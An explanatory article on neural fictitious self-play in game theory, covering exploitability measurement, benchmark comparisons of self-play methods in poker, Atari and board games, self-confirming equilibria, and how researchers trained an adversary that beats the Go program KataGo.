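The 0.1 in the first step is the anticipatory parameter, written η, and the method wouldn't work without it. If both agents always played their average strategies, each could still learn a best response, but neither would ever play it, so the reservoirs would stay empty and the averages would never change. If both always played their best responses, their average strategies would have no effect on the games, and NFSP would reduce to two DQNs, each learning against the other's current strategy. With η at 0.1, each agent plays its average strategy in nine games out of ten on average, which lets its opponent learn against that strategy, and plays its best response in the rest, which adds the data used to train the average.

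The mixture can also be read as a short-term forecast of a player's average strategy. Shamma and Arslan (2005), in *Dynamic fictitious play, dynamic gradient play, and distributed convergence to Nash equilibria*, studied players who respond to the opponent's average plus η times its current rate of change. In fictitious play the average π always moves in the direction β − π, towards the latest best response β. The forecast is therefore π + η(β − π), which equals (1 − η)π + ηβ, the mixture that NFSP agents play. Responding to this forecast can make fictitious play more stable near an equilibrium, if η suits the game.

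A best response to the forecast mixture isn't quite a best response to the average strategy. At η = 0.1, the average makes up 90% of the mixture, so the best response must offset any loss against the average by gaining at least nine times as much against the other 10%. Its shortfall against the average can therefore be as large as one ninth of the game's payoff range. At η = 0.5, the same reasoning gives a limit equal to the whole range, so it is no restriction. The 2015 method could avoid this problem by setting η to 1/k in round k, which makes the mixture identical to the next average. NFSP keeps η fixed because a shrinking η would leave less and less best-response play for the average network to learn from.

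### What the convergence theorem allows

Fictitious play with exact best responses converges, but a network never finds an exact best response. Leslie and Collins (2004), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, worked out how much error the theorem can stand. Their process updates the average by

σₙ₊₁ = (1 − αₙ₊₁)σₙ + αₙ₊₁(bₙ + Mₙ₊₁)

where bₙ earns within εₙ of a best response to σₙ, and Mₙ₊₁ is a disturbance. In two-player zero-sum games the average converges to the set of Nash equilibria under three conditions. The step sizes α must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The best-response errors ε must also go to zero, at any speed. And the disturbances must cancel out over long stretches of play, as independent random errors do. Ordinary fictitious play is the case with α = 1/n and no errors.

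Heinrich and colleagues proved that fictitious play with reach-weighted averaging, played out move by move, is a process of this kind, so the guarantee applies to it too. NFSP is based on this theory, which allows approximate best responses only if the approximation keeps improving throughout training.

NFSP doesn't ensure that the error in its best responses shrinks. Each change in the opponent's average strategy can make the agent's last best response worse, and Heinrich and colleagues worked out by how much. Suppose a game's payoffs span 10 points and the current response falls short of the best by 0.1. If the average's next update has a step size of α = 1/100, the same response can fall short by up to 0.1 + 0.01 × 9.9, or 0.199, against the new average, so the learner may have to make up about 0.1 to keep the error from growing. At α = 1/10,000, it may have to make up about 0.001. They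 took this as a sign that a fixed amount of learning per iteration might be enough, but left open whether it guarantees convergence. *Optimize Neural Fictitious Self-Play in Regret Minimization Thinking* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) addresses the slow and uneven decline of this error by replacing the DQN with a learner based on regret matching, which lowered exploitability faster in Leduc.

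The averaging step also introduces errors. The sampled games give the correct average only if the agent plays all its past best responses against the same opponent strategy, since changes in the opponent's strategy also affect how often each state occurs. In NFSP the opponent keeps changing, which biases the average. Heinrich and colleagues argued that this bias should fade because the opponent's average strategy changes more and more slowly, which is plausible but not a proof. Gradient descent on a finite memory adds further error. A network too small to represent the strategy also adds error, which further training can't remove.

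Heinrich and Silver added errors to exact fictitious play to see how much harm they did. With random noise in the best-response calculation, results got worse as the noise grew, but they kept improving with training at every noise level. With a constant step size in place of 1/n, exploitability levelled off. These results are somewhat reassuring, but random noise is the mildest kind of error. A network that misjudges a rare betting sequence tends to misjudge it in the same direction each time, so the errors don't cancel. In *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that even in matching pennies, NFSP took over 3,000 iterations to settle, compared with about 200 for exact fictitious play.

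### Three strategies in one agent

A trained NFSP agent can play any of three strategies when deployed. The best-response strategy takes the action with the highest Q-value. The average strategy samples actions from the average network's probabilities. The greedy-average strategy always takes that network's most probable action.

The convergence claim applies only to the average strategy. The best response, which is the current strategy, keeps cycling. The greedy-average strategy, which always takes the average network's most likely action, can be much easier to exploit than the average strategy itself. If the average network plays Heads 51% of the time in matching pennies, an exploiter wins at most 0.02 per round against it, but wins 1 per round against the greedy version, which always plays Heads. Where an equilibrium requires mixing, always taking the most likely action departs from it,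 no matter how well the network has learned.

### The experiments in Leduc hold'em

Leduc is small enough that Heinrich and Silver could calculate exploitability exactly. They tuned the settings for a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, then tried other sizes with the same settings. Larger networks did better throughout. The average strategies came close to an equilibrium but did not reach one. Their exploitability fell to 0.06, a level exact fictitious play typically reaches after about 1,000 iterations.

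They then changed one component at a time:

| Change to NFSP | Result in Leduc |
|---|---|
| Sliding window in place of the reservoir | Exploitability diverged |
| η = 0.5 in place of 0.1 | Progress levelled off early |
| Reservoir that favours recent entries | Noisy results |

The sliding window keeps only the latest best responses, so the average network forgets the earlier ones. Each agent then responds to the other's recent play instead of its whole history, and the two go back to chasing each other's latest strategies, which averaging was supposed to stop. Heinrich and Silver thought the plateau at 0.5 most likely occurred because such a large value breaks the stability conditions of Shamma and Arslan's forecast.

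Heinrich and Silver used a plain DQN to test whether averaging works when the average strategy doesn't influence play. They set η to 1, so that the agents always played their best responses, and trained a separate network to learn the agents' average strategy. They tried all twelve combinations of three learning rates, two exploration levels and two kinds of memory, and kept the best. The DQN's own strategy was highly exploitable, as any deterministic strategy tends to be in poker. Its average strategy didn't approach an equilibrium either.

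The second result needs explaining because a DQN also learns a best response to its opponent's past play, at least in principle. Heinrich and Silver attributed the result to the training data. Agents that always play their latest best response produce similar games that cover few states, and those states change whenever the response does. NFSP agents mostly play a slowly changing average strategy, so their networks train on a broader and more stable range of states. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't rule out alternatives. Setting η to 1 also means that agents no longer learn against their opponents' average strategies, and that alone means the theorem no longer applies.

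Mareddy (2026) found the same contrast in a different game. In *Energy as a Concealable State*, a battery-powered drone guards targets against an attacker who can't see its charge. When both sides trained as independent DQNs, the share of attacks the drone stopped fell from 0.25 in the first half of training to 0.09 in the second, as the attacker settled on a way through. With NFSP, the share stopped by the drone's average strategy settled near 0.87 in one run, while a second run was noisier. Neither figure measures exploitability. Mareddy calculated that a sensible hand-written patrol with the same battery size stops only a quarter of attacks by a worst-case attacker. The 0.87 may therefore reflect a weak attacker as much as a strong patrol.

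### Win rates in limit Texas hold'em

Heinrich and Silver's larger test was two-player limit Texas hold'em. The agent received the cards and betting history as a list of 288 numbers, with no human-designed measure of hand strength. It had two networks of four hidden layers each, a circular memory of 600,000 transitions and a reservoir of 30 million entries. The best of the nine configurations they tried used a reservoir that favours recent play, giving each new entry at least a 25% chance of being stored. That minimum keeps the step size from shrinking to zero, which violates another of Leslie and Collins's conditions.

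For limit hold'em, the paper gives no exploitability figure, only results of matches against the top three programs from the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Results are measured in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750, and expert humans typically win 40 to 60 in high-stakes online games. NFSP lost 52.1 to escabeche, 17.4 to SmooCT and 13.6 to Hyperborean, each plus or minus about 9. These margins were similar to those between the stronger competition programs, and Heinrich and Silver concluded that NFSP was competitive with superhuman poker programs.

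These results are for the greedy-average strategy, which is not claimed to converge. During training, the average strategy lost about 50 per hand to SmooCT, while the greedy version lost only about 20. Always taking the most likely action probably helped because it removed unlikely actions, many of them left over from early, poor best responses. The better results against these programs don't show how the greedy version would do against a worst-case opponent.

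A match result, like a trained exploiter's winnings, gives only a lower bound on exploitability. The loss to escabeche means that the greedy-average strategy's exploitability is at least about 52, allowing for luck in the match. How much higher it is remains unknown, because Heinrich and Silver tested NFSP against only three opponents, none of which had trained against it or searched for its weaknesses.

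The gap can be very large. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, made the first exact calculation of exploitability in limit hold'em. The game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, and a program examining three billion a second would need ten years to go through them once. By grouping states that look the same to an onlooker who can't see the private cards, among other savings, they cut the work to 76 processor-days. They applied the method to programs from the 2010 competition, in the same unit as above:

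| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper finished first in the competition, but it was more than twice as exploitable as two programs that it only just beat. Five of the seven programs are within 9 of each other in the match column, yet their exploitability ranges from 135 to 399. A perfect exploiter would beat even the least exploitable program by more than two and a half times the 50 per hand that a professional aims to win. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent was unlikely to win that much without knowing the program's strategy in advance.

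PULPO most resembles NFSP's greedy-average strategy because it also never mixes its actions. It won that year's event for taking the most money from the whole field.

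## Measuring exploitability, and how neural fictitious self-play scores

Johanson and colleagues could calculate exactly how much each limit hold'em program would lose to a perfect exploiter because the programs' strategies were fixed. Every exploitability score for neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) comes from the same kind of calculation or an approximation of it. The ranking of NFSP and its competitors has varied with the game and the method of measurement.

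### Calculating a best response exactly

A one-bet poker hand shows the method. Each player puts 1 into the pot. The first player gets a strong or a weak card with equal probability, and the second player always holds a card between the two. The first player can bet 1 more or check. After a check, the player with the higher card wins the pot. After a bet, the second player can fold and lose 1, or call, in which case the player with the higher card wins 2 from the other.

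Suppose the first player's frozen strategy always bets the strong card and bluffs with the weak card 60% of the time. When the second player faces a bet, the strong card has weight 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the weak card has weight 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The second player can't tell the two cases apart and must choose one action for both:

- calling earns 0.5 × (−2) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.4
- folding earns 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8

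The best response therefore always calls. In the other 20% of hands, the first player checks a weak card and the second player wins 1, so the best response earns −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2 per hand. At equilibrium, the first player bluffs with a third of the weak cards, so the second player earns at most −1/3 per hand. By bluffing too often, the first player wins about 0.13 less per hand against the best response.

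In a longer game the exploiter acts several times, so the calculation starts from its last decisions and works back to its first. At each of the exploiter's information states s it computes

V(s) = maxₐ [ g(s, a) + Σ V(s′) ]

Here g(s, a) is the total payoff from games that end after action a without another decision by the exploiter, and the sum runs over the information states s′ in which the exploiter might act next. The calculation weights each payoff by the probability that chance and the frozen opponent would produce that line of play. Adding the values at the exploiter's first decisions to the payoff from any games that end before it acts gives the best response's expected payoff. Doing this once from each seat gives the exploitability.

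A single pass is enough, but it covers the whole game, and the frozen network must be evaluated at every information state to get its probabilities. Most papers have therefore given exact scores only for tiny games such as Leduc hold'em, which has 936 information states. Rudolph and colleagues released a program that handles games with up to 27 million information states. It represents each strategy by its reach probabilities, which take about a thousandth of the space of the full game tree, and it recomputes payoffs as needed instead of storing them. In liar's dice with two four-sided dice per player, it found a best response in 0.45 seconds, against 527 seconds for OpenSpiel, the standard library. With five-sided dice, it took 11 seconds, while OpenSpiel ran out of memory on a machine with 256 gigabytes.

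The exact method is still impractical for games much smaller than the ones people play for money. Yu and colleagues estimate that their version of two-player no-limit hold'em, which allows 16 actions per decision, has more than 10²⁰ information states. A computer that queried the frozen network a billion times a second would need about 4,000 years to collect its probabilities for every state once.

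### Training an exploiter instead

When researchers can't compute exploitability exactly, they train an exploiter and use its winnings as a lower bound. The gap between this bound and a best response's winnings depends on how long the exploiter trains, how large its network is, and whether its early, mostly random play happens to find the weakness.

Local best response, which Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling introduced in 2017 for no-limit hold'em, is a way to bound exploitability that takes less computation and involves no training. It uses the frozen program's own probabilities to track which cards the program is likely to hold. At each turn it takes the fold, call or bet that would earn the most if both players only checked and called from then on. That assumption is crude, so the method is far from a true best response, but it still won more from some leading programs of the time than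 they would have lost by folding every hand.

Lisý and Tomáš Holeček used trained exploiters to test *NashDreamer*, a method in which agents learn partly from games simulated by a learned model of the rules. They calculated exact scores in three games but needed exploiters for two larger ones, Battleship and a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel. For each frozen strategy, they trained ten exploiters from each seat for 3,000 gradient steps, tested each over 100,000 games, and added together the best result from each seat. They warn that these scores are comparable only with others from the same training budget, and never with exact ones. Yu and colleagues gave their exploiters 10,000 updates, so scores from the two papers can't be compared, even for the same game.

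Choosing the best of several noisy measurements also biases an estimate upward. Ten equally strong exploiters will have different average winnings after a short test because of chance, and the highest will overstate what any of them can win on average. This effect is tiny with 100,000 test games, but it matters more when a paper reports the peak of an exploiter's learning curve, where each point averages only a few games.

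Passive play can also produce a low exploitability score. Savcı found that in a game with rare rewards, an agent that never engages can be impossible to exploit, and left such games out of the experiments. The low score is correct, because an agent that avoids all contact can't lose, but it doesn't measure how well the agent plays.

### Why match results are a poor substitute

Matches between programs are easier to run than exploiters are to train, but they don't measure exploitability. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors tournament has three players who always choose rock and one who always chooses scissors. A newcomer who always plays paper wins 1 per round from each rock player and loses 1 to the scissors player, averaging 0.5. A newcomer who chooses evenly among the three moves averages 0. The paper player scores higher, yet its exploitability is 1, the highest possible, while the even mixture's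 is 0. A direct match between the two newcomers ends level on average, so it doesn't show this difference either. If the field had three scissors players and one rock player instead, the paper player would average −0.5.

Holeček and Lisý saw something similar in the Goofspiel experiments for *NashDreamer*, where they ran Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) with and without the learned model. Summed over both seats, the trained exploiters won 0.17 from the version with the model and 0.36 from the version without it, though results varied widely between training runs. The two versions did equally well in head-to-head matches, but in Battleship the model-based agents won their matches.

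Match results and exploitability often agree. Yu and colleagues found that they gave broadly the same ranking in their three largest games. Strong programs tend to be hard both to beat and to exploit, so match results are reasonable evidence when nothing better is available, but they can't rule out a weakness that none of the competing programs has learned to attack.

### A score belongs to one frozen strategy

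Exploitability is a property of a particular pair of strategies, and a training run produces thousands of pairs. Even at the end of training, NFSP has three strategies that could be measured: its best response, its average strategy and the greedy version of that average. Readers can't interpret a claim that "NFSP has an exploitability of 0.06" without knowing which of these the researchers froze, and when.

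Savcı's paper, which proposes the self-play method GARIP, shows how much it can matter whether the current or the average strategy is scored. For one-shot games it scores the current strategy, and plain self-play in rock-paper-scissors ended at 1.999, where the score is the sum of both players' gains and 2 is the worst possible. For poker it scores the average strategy, even for magnetic mirror descent (MMD) and R-NaD, which are designed to make averaging unnecessary. A low score in the poker table would therefore not mean that the final network is safe to deploy.

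Measured exploitability also depends on when the policy is frozen. In one of the experiments described below, a fresh exploiter won 0.50 per game from NFSP after 40,000 training games and 0.61 after 50,000. Stopping at 40,000 games would have made the same method look better.

### Fresh exploiters against NFSP in 2022

Ding, Su and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, trained NFSP and several other methods for 50,000 games each. They then froze the results and trained new deep Q-networks (DQNs) from scratch to beat them. The other methods included:

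- **Self-play** in its simplest form, without averaging.
- **Fictitious self-play**, which keeps every past best response and picks one at random for each game, so it needs no average network.
- **Policy-space response oracles (PSRO)**, which best-responds to a calculated mixture of past strategies.
- **Nash DQN**, their own proposal, which learns the value of every pair of simultaneous actions and plays the equilibrium of the resulting small table. One version also trains against an exploiter.

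The first test used two randomly generated games in which both players see the whole state and move at the same time. The smaller game has three states, three actions per player and three rounds, and the larger has six of each. The table shows what the exploiter earned per game, with the spread across individual games after the ± sign.

| Frozen strategy | Smaller game | Larger game |
|---|---|---|
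| Self-play | 0.74 ± 0.71 | 1.37 ± 1.32 |
| Fictitious self-play | 0.68 ± 0.81 | 0.83 ± 1.34 |
| NFSP | 0.61 ± 0.86 | 0.51 ± 1.41 |
| PSRO | 0.43 ± 1.11 | 0.70 ± 1.34 |
| Nash DQN | 0.39 ± 1.04 | 0.15 ± 1.34 |
| Nash DQN with exploiter | 0.32 ± 1.00 | 0.20 ± 1.43 |
| Exact equilibrium | 0.27 ± 1.03 | 0.05 ± 1.37 |

The games favour the exploiter's seat, so even an equilibrium strategy loses an average of 0.30 per game to a perfect opponent in the smaller game and 0.13 in the larger. NFSP lost about 0.32 more than that in the smaller game and 0.38 more in the larger. The spreads in the table describe single games. Each average covers 1,000 games, so its error is about 0.03 to 0.04, and the gap between NFSP and the equilibrium is much larger than luck would produce. The table doesn't show how much a second NFSP training run would have differed. More training hardly helped in the smaller game,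 where NFSP's exploiter won 0.61 after both 10,000 and 50,000 games.

The last row is a control in which the exploiter faced the true equilibrium. Nobody can win more than the game value against it, and the exploiter fell short of that value by 0.03 in the smaller game and 0.08 in the larger. Ding and colleagues took this as evidence that DQN exploiters come close to a best response. But the test is easy, because every action in the exploiter's own equilibrium strategy does equally well against an equilibrium opponent, so there are many best responses. A strategy with one narrow weakness has far fewer, and the control doesn't show that a DQN would find them.

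The second test used five two-player Atari games and a volleyball game, all symmetric, so an exploiter that does no better than its victim scores 0. Ding and colleagues cut every game off after 300 steps. They trained each method with five random seeds and gave each exploiter 10,000 games.

| Game | Self-play | Fictitious self-play | NFSP | PSRO | Nash DQN | Nash DQN with exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
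| Slime Volleyball | 0.00 ± 0.20 | 0.54 ± 0.29 | 0.58 ± 0.24 | −0.03 ± 0.48 | 0.20 ± 0.71 | −0.02 ± 0.87 |
| Boxing | 68.89 ± 42.27 | 89.30 ± 9.26 | 27.63 ± 26.04 | 85.20 ± 15.58 | −74.57 ± 26.96 | 36.92 ± 29.91 |
| Double Dunk | 5.75 ± 2.54 | 6.03 ± 0.58 | 2.61 ± 1.84 | 6.95 ± 0.40 | −0.25 ± 0.42 | 1.76 ± 1.10 |
| Pong | 4.84 ± 1.23 | 5.34 ± 0.89 | 3.59 ± 0.78 | 5.02 ± 0.33 | −1.72 ± 2.61 | 0.43 ± 2.08 |
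| Tennis | 4.35 ± 0.87 | 2.87 ± 1.15 | 3.11 ± 1.09 | 3.48 ± 1.74 | −0.35 ± 0.51 | 1.88 ± 1.18 |
| Surround | 1.64 ± 0.42 | 1.77 ± 0.25 | 1.32 ± 0.49 | 1.71 ± 0.40 | 1.03 ± 0.29 | 1.33 ± 0.24 |

NFSP lost to its exploiters in all six games, but it was the least exploited of the four older methods in Boxing, Double Dunk, Pong and Surround. Its Boxing result, 27.6 with a spread of 26.0, is consistent with anything from a near draw to a heavy loss. The paper's main text and appendix give conflicting accounts of whether these figures come from the best models or from averages, and a companion table puts NFSP's loss in Double Dunk at 4.6 instead of 2.6. Exploiters beat NFSP in both tables, but small differences between neighbouring columns are weak evidence.

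Ding and colleagues read the negative scores as a sign that Nash DQN is extremely hard to exploit, but weak exploiters would explain the scores equally well. In a symmetric game, an exploiter that copied the frozen agent would draw on average, so a true best response can never score below 0. An exploiter that loses Boxing by 75 points is therefore far from the best response, and its failure puts almost no limit on how much a better one could win. To check, they gave exploiters five times as many games in five of the environments. Most of the Nash DQN agents remained hard to exploit, but in Double Dunk the exploiter did better with the longer training.

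In Boxing, an agent trained by plain self-play sometimes learned to stay in a corner of the ring and avoid its opponent. This tactic works against opponents that have never had to look for a hiding boxer. Once the exploiter learned to reach the corner, it quickly began to win by a wide margin. If the exploiter had stopped training before then, the hiding agent would have received an excellent score.

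### Seven thousand runs with exact scores

Rudolph and colleagues avoid the weak-exploiter problem by calculating exploitability exactly. They compared seven deep-learning methods in five games. One is liar's dice, in which players bid on the combined roll of hidden dice. The other four are classical and "abrupt" versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. All four use 3 × 3 boards, and neither player sees the other's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell picks again in the classical versions and loses the turn in the abrupt versions.

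In dark hex, the classical hidden-information version of Hex, the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins. Every second-player strategy therefore does equally badly against a best response, so exploitability in this game measures only how well a method plays as the first player.

The methods fall into three groups. NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER adapt older algorithms whose proofs concern averages or mixtures of strategies; ESCHER is a deep version of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). R-NaD adds regularization to the rewards. The other three are ordinary policy-gradient methods: proximal policy optimization (PPO), its variant phasic policy gradient (PPG), and MMD, which Rudolph and colleagues built by adding one term to PPO.

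They tried 50 settings for every method in every game, with three random seeds each, for a total of 5,250 runs. Then they ran the five best settings per method and game with ten new seeds each, another 1,750 runs. The new seeds remove the luck involved in picking the best of 50 noisy results. Every run lasted 10 million steps, and every method used the same size of network. They also checked their version of NFSP against OpenSpiel's results in Leduc, and it matched.

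The three policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability, with similar scores. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly almost everywhere, apart from some runs that found a perfect strategy in dark hex. ESCHER was never competitive.

They also played the best strategies against each other. The table shows NFSP's average result per game, counting a win as 1, when it plays each seat half the time.

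| Game | Information states | vs MMD | vs PPO | vs PPG | vs ESCHER | vs PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 15.7 million | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 | +0.27 | +0.46 |
| Dark hex | 6.1 million | −0.23 | −0.22 | −0.22 | +0.31 | +0.24 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 27.3 million | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.18 | +0.07 | +0.21 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | −0.30 | −0.28 | −0.29 | −0.02 | +0.23 |
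| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.11 | +0.04 | +0.23 |

Since dark hex has no draws, −0.23 means that NFSP won about 38% of its games against MMD. MMD did better than NFSP in both the match results and the exact scores.

PPO's good results surprised many researchers, because plain policy-gradient self-play has no theoretical guarantee and earlier papers had used it as a weak baseline. Rudolph and colleagues traced much of the difference from those papers to one setting, the entropy coefficient, which rewards a player for keeping its choices random and so acts much like the uniform magnet in MMD. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven widely used libraries range from 0 to 0.01, so anyone who ran PPO with the defaults would have seen it fail.

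The ranking may not be final either, because NFSP may also have good settings that nobody has tried. The search started the policy-gradient methods from an entropy coefficient that had already worked for MMD in this kind of game, while NFSP mostly started from OpenSpiel's defaults. Samuel Sokota, who led the work on MMD, is also an author of the comparison paper. The paper states that readers should scrutinize its tuning, and it includes the results of every run.

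Rudolph and colleagues list further limits and say that they have not established their hypothesis about policy gradients. Four of the five games resemble each other. All methods still seemed to be improving after 10 million steps, so a longer run might change their ranking. They also tested only the original NFSP, although researchers have proposed many variants. Yu and colleagues later tested one such variant, replacing the DQN inside NFSP with PPO. It often converged more slowly than their own regularized method, NashPG, and sometimes never caught up. NashPG also beat this version of NFSP in matches of liar's dice, no-limit hold'em and Battleship.

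### Why small poker games give a different ranking

In June 2026 Savcı published a table that seems to contradict all this. The game is Kuhn poker, which has three cards, one possible bet and 12 information states. Each player is a small neural network, and the scores are exact. The table shows each score both as published, which is the sum of the two players' gains, and halved, which is the exploitability.

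| Method | Sum of gains | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play with exact best responses | 0.043 | 0.022 |
| GARIP | 0.076 | 0.038 |
| R-NaD | 0.301 | 0.151 |
| Plain self-play | 0.373 | 0.187 |
| MMD | 0.538 | 0.269 |

GARIP is a regularized method like MMD, but its magnet is the running average of the player's own past strategies instead of a fixed point. Fictitious play ranks first here, and MMD ranks last, behind plain self-play. A player who picks every action at random in Kuhn poker has a sum of 0.917, so MMD got less than halfway from random play to equilibrium.

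The first row scores fictitious play with exact best responses, not NFSP. Kuhn poker is small enough for a program to check all 64 deterministic strategies in each round and pick the true best response. NFSP has to learn its best responses from samples, which introduces errors. The table shows how fictitious play does without those errors, but not how much they increase exploitability.

MMD probably came last mostly because of its settings, since the temperature determines how far from equilibrium it ends up when the magnet is fixed. Savcı ran the competing methods at default settings in poker and says that a tuned R-NaD would probably close much of the gap to GARIP. Yu and colleagues found that a regularization strength of 0.2 worked well for MMD, R-NaD and NashPG in both Kuhn poker and Leduc.

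In *NashDreamer*, from September 2026, Holeček and Lisý ran MMD with the settings of Rudolph and colleagues and didn't adjust them for each game. In Leduc and a five-card version of Goofspiel, both small enough for exact scores, MMD approached equilibrium faster than R-NaD. Savcı's Leduc experiment had the opposite result, with a sum of gains of 0.55 for MMD and 0.23 for R-NaD. The two experiments also differ in other ways, since Savcı used tables of probabilities instead of networks and scored the averages. But they show that a small game doesn't by itself make MMD fail.

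The same fixed settings did worse in 13-card Goofspiel, where trained exploiters won 0.73 from MMD and 0.36 from R-NaD. One setting can't suit every game, because how much a player can lose at a given distance from equilibrium depends on the payoffs.

Other features of a game can also reverse a ranking. Savcı trained exploiters against five methods in board games. In Connect Four, the exploiter won 79% of its games against plain self-play and 43% against GARIP. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess, it won only 25% against plain self-play, 43% against GARIP and 87% against MMD. Savcı argues that plain self-play doesn't cycle in Animal Shogi, so regularization only pulls the players away from good moves. Consistent with this, plain self-play became steadily harder to exploit during training in Animal Shogi but stayed easy to beat in Connect Four.

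Game size affects how NFSP scores. Rudolph and colleagues argue that tiny games and large games test different skills. A method trained on Kuhn poker visits each of the 12 information states many times, so its score depends on how precisely it finds the right probabilities. This favours fictitious play with exact best responses and penalises any permanent bias, such as the one from MMD's fixed magnet. In a large game, no method gets near that precision in 10 million steps, so a bias that dominates the score in Kuhn poker may be small compared with the error from everything the network hasn't yet learned.

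Fictitious play itself also converges more slowly as games grow. Rudolph and colleagues ran the exact version, with perfect best responses and no networks, for 512 rounds in their large games. Its exploitability was still 0.10 in phantom tic-tac-toe, 0.19 in abrupt dark hex and 0.29 in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe. Discounted CFR, a relative of CFR+, reached about 0.001 or less in all three after the same number of rounds. NFSP has the same slow convergence, plus the errors of two networks. It also covered far less of the game. The exact method goes through every position in every round, up to 29 billion of them, while NFSP had 10 million steps in total. Abrupt dark hex has 27 million information states, so a single NFSP run could have visited at most 37% of them. In the rest, NFSP's probabilities are whatever its network outputs without training on those states, and an exploiter can steer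 the game there.

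## Situations that self-play rarely reaches, and training against exploiters to reach them

Self-play trains a network only on the situations that come up in its games. A game with two decisions shows how much the network can lose in other situations. Player 1 can enter or stay out, and staying out ends the game with 0 for both players. If player 1 enters, player 2 picks L or R. Player 1 loses 1 after L and wins 1 after R, and player 2 gets the opposite payoff. Player 2 should therefore always pick L, and player 1 should stay out, so the value of the game is 0.

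Suppose both players learn from the games they play, and player 2 happens to pick L 80% of the time early in training. Entering then earns player 1 an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Player 1 learns to stay out, and once its exploratory moves stop, it never enters again. Player 2's choice then gets no more training, but it can still change. If this game is part of a larger one, the same network also picks player 2's moves elsewhere, and each update for those moves slightly changes how often it picks L here. Suppose these changes lower the probability of L to 30%.

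The drift is not visible in the self-play results, because player 1 stays out and both players average exactly the game value. Player 1's estimate for entering is still −0.6 because no new game changes it. An exploiter in player 1's seat enters and wins 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per game. It can win nothing from the other seat, so the exploitability of the pair is 0.2.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines a weaker kind of equilibrium that fits this case. Each player best-responds to its beliefs about the opponent, but those beliefs only have to be correct along the path that play actually takes. Player 1 wrongly believes that player 2 mostly picks L, but staying out never produces any evidence against this belief, so the two strategies can repeat forever. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Lucas Critique* calls an objectively false belief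 a "superstition".

Staying out is also the outcome of the Nash equilibria in which player 2 picks L at least half the time. Levine and Fudenberg looked for general conditions under which self-confirming and Nash equilibria have the same outcomes. Kamada's *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (2010) disproved one of their theorems about outcomes and proved a version with a stricter condition. Matching a Nash outcome doesn't protect player 2, because the exploiter plays against player 2's whole strategy, including the part that self-play never used.

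The algorithms behind the convergence theorems don't get stuck here, because they evaluate actions that nobody is playing. In every round, exact fictitious play compares staying out with entering against player 2's average strategy, and enters as soon as entering has the higher payoff. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) also scores both actions in every round. With either algorithm, player 1 would exploit the drift and player 2 would learn to pick L. Methods that learn from sampled games lose this protection once the samples stop including entries. The averaging in neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) restores some of it. If player 1 entered in only the first 1,000 of its 100,000 stored best responses, its average strategy still enters 1% of the time, so player 2 gets some practice responding to entry.

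Ordinary approximation error, such as the noise in NFSP's two networks, usually shrinks with more data or a larger network, but neither helps player 2. Doubling the number of self-play games adds more data on staying out but still none on what follows an entry. The training loss doesn't show the problem either, because it averages only over situations that came up.

Random exploration works if it takes only a few unusual moves to reach the weakness. If player 1 entered by chance in 1% of games, player 2 would get about a hundred chances to learn in 10,000 games. But each further unusual move required lowers the odds, and a line of five such moves, each with a probability of 1%, comes up on average once in ten billion games. For comparison, KataGo's public training run has played about 106 million games since November 2020.

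### How the attack on KataGo worked

KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a tree search that looks ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits per move. During self-play, the search uses this network to predict the opponent's replies, which is appropriate because the opponent is also KataGo.

Wang and colleagues kept this design for their adversary, except that its search used its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network for KataGo's replies, so it looked for moves that work against KataGo in particular. The adversary started from random weights, which encouraged it to explore. At that stage it would have lost every game to a superhuman opponent and learned little, so they first trained it against an early version of KataGo from its published training history. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved on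 to a later version or gave KataGo more search.

The first weakness Wang and colleagues found was almost a technicality of scoring. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained on, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones are doomed. The adversary left a few such stones in KataGo's territory. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of the games that followed.

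They repeated the procedure against the patched program and found the cyclic attack. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo's network typically puts its own chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Training this adversary took 2,223 days of computing on a single graphics processor (GPU). Its results, always with 600 visits per move of its own, were:

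| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

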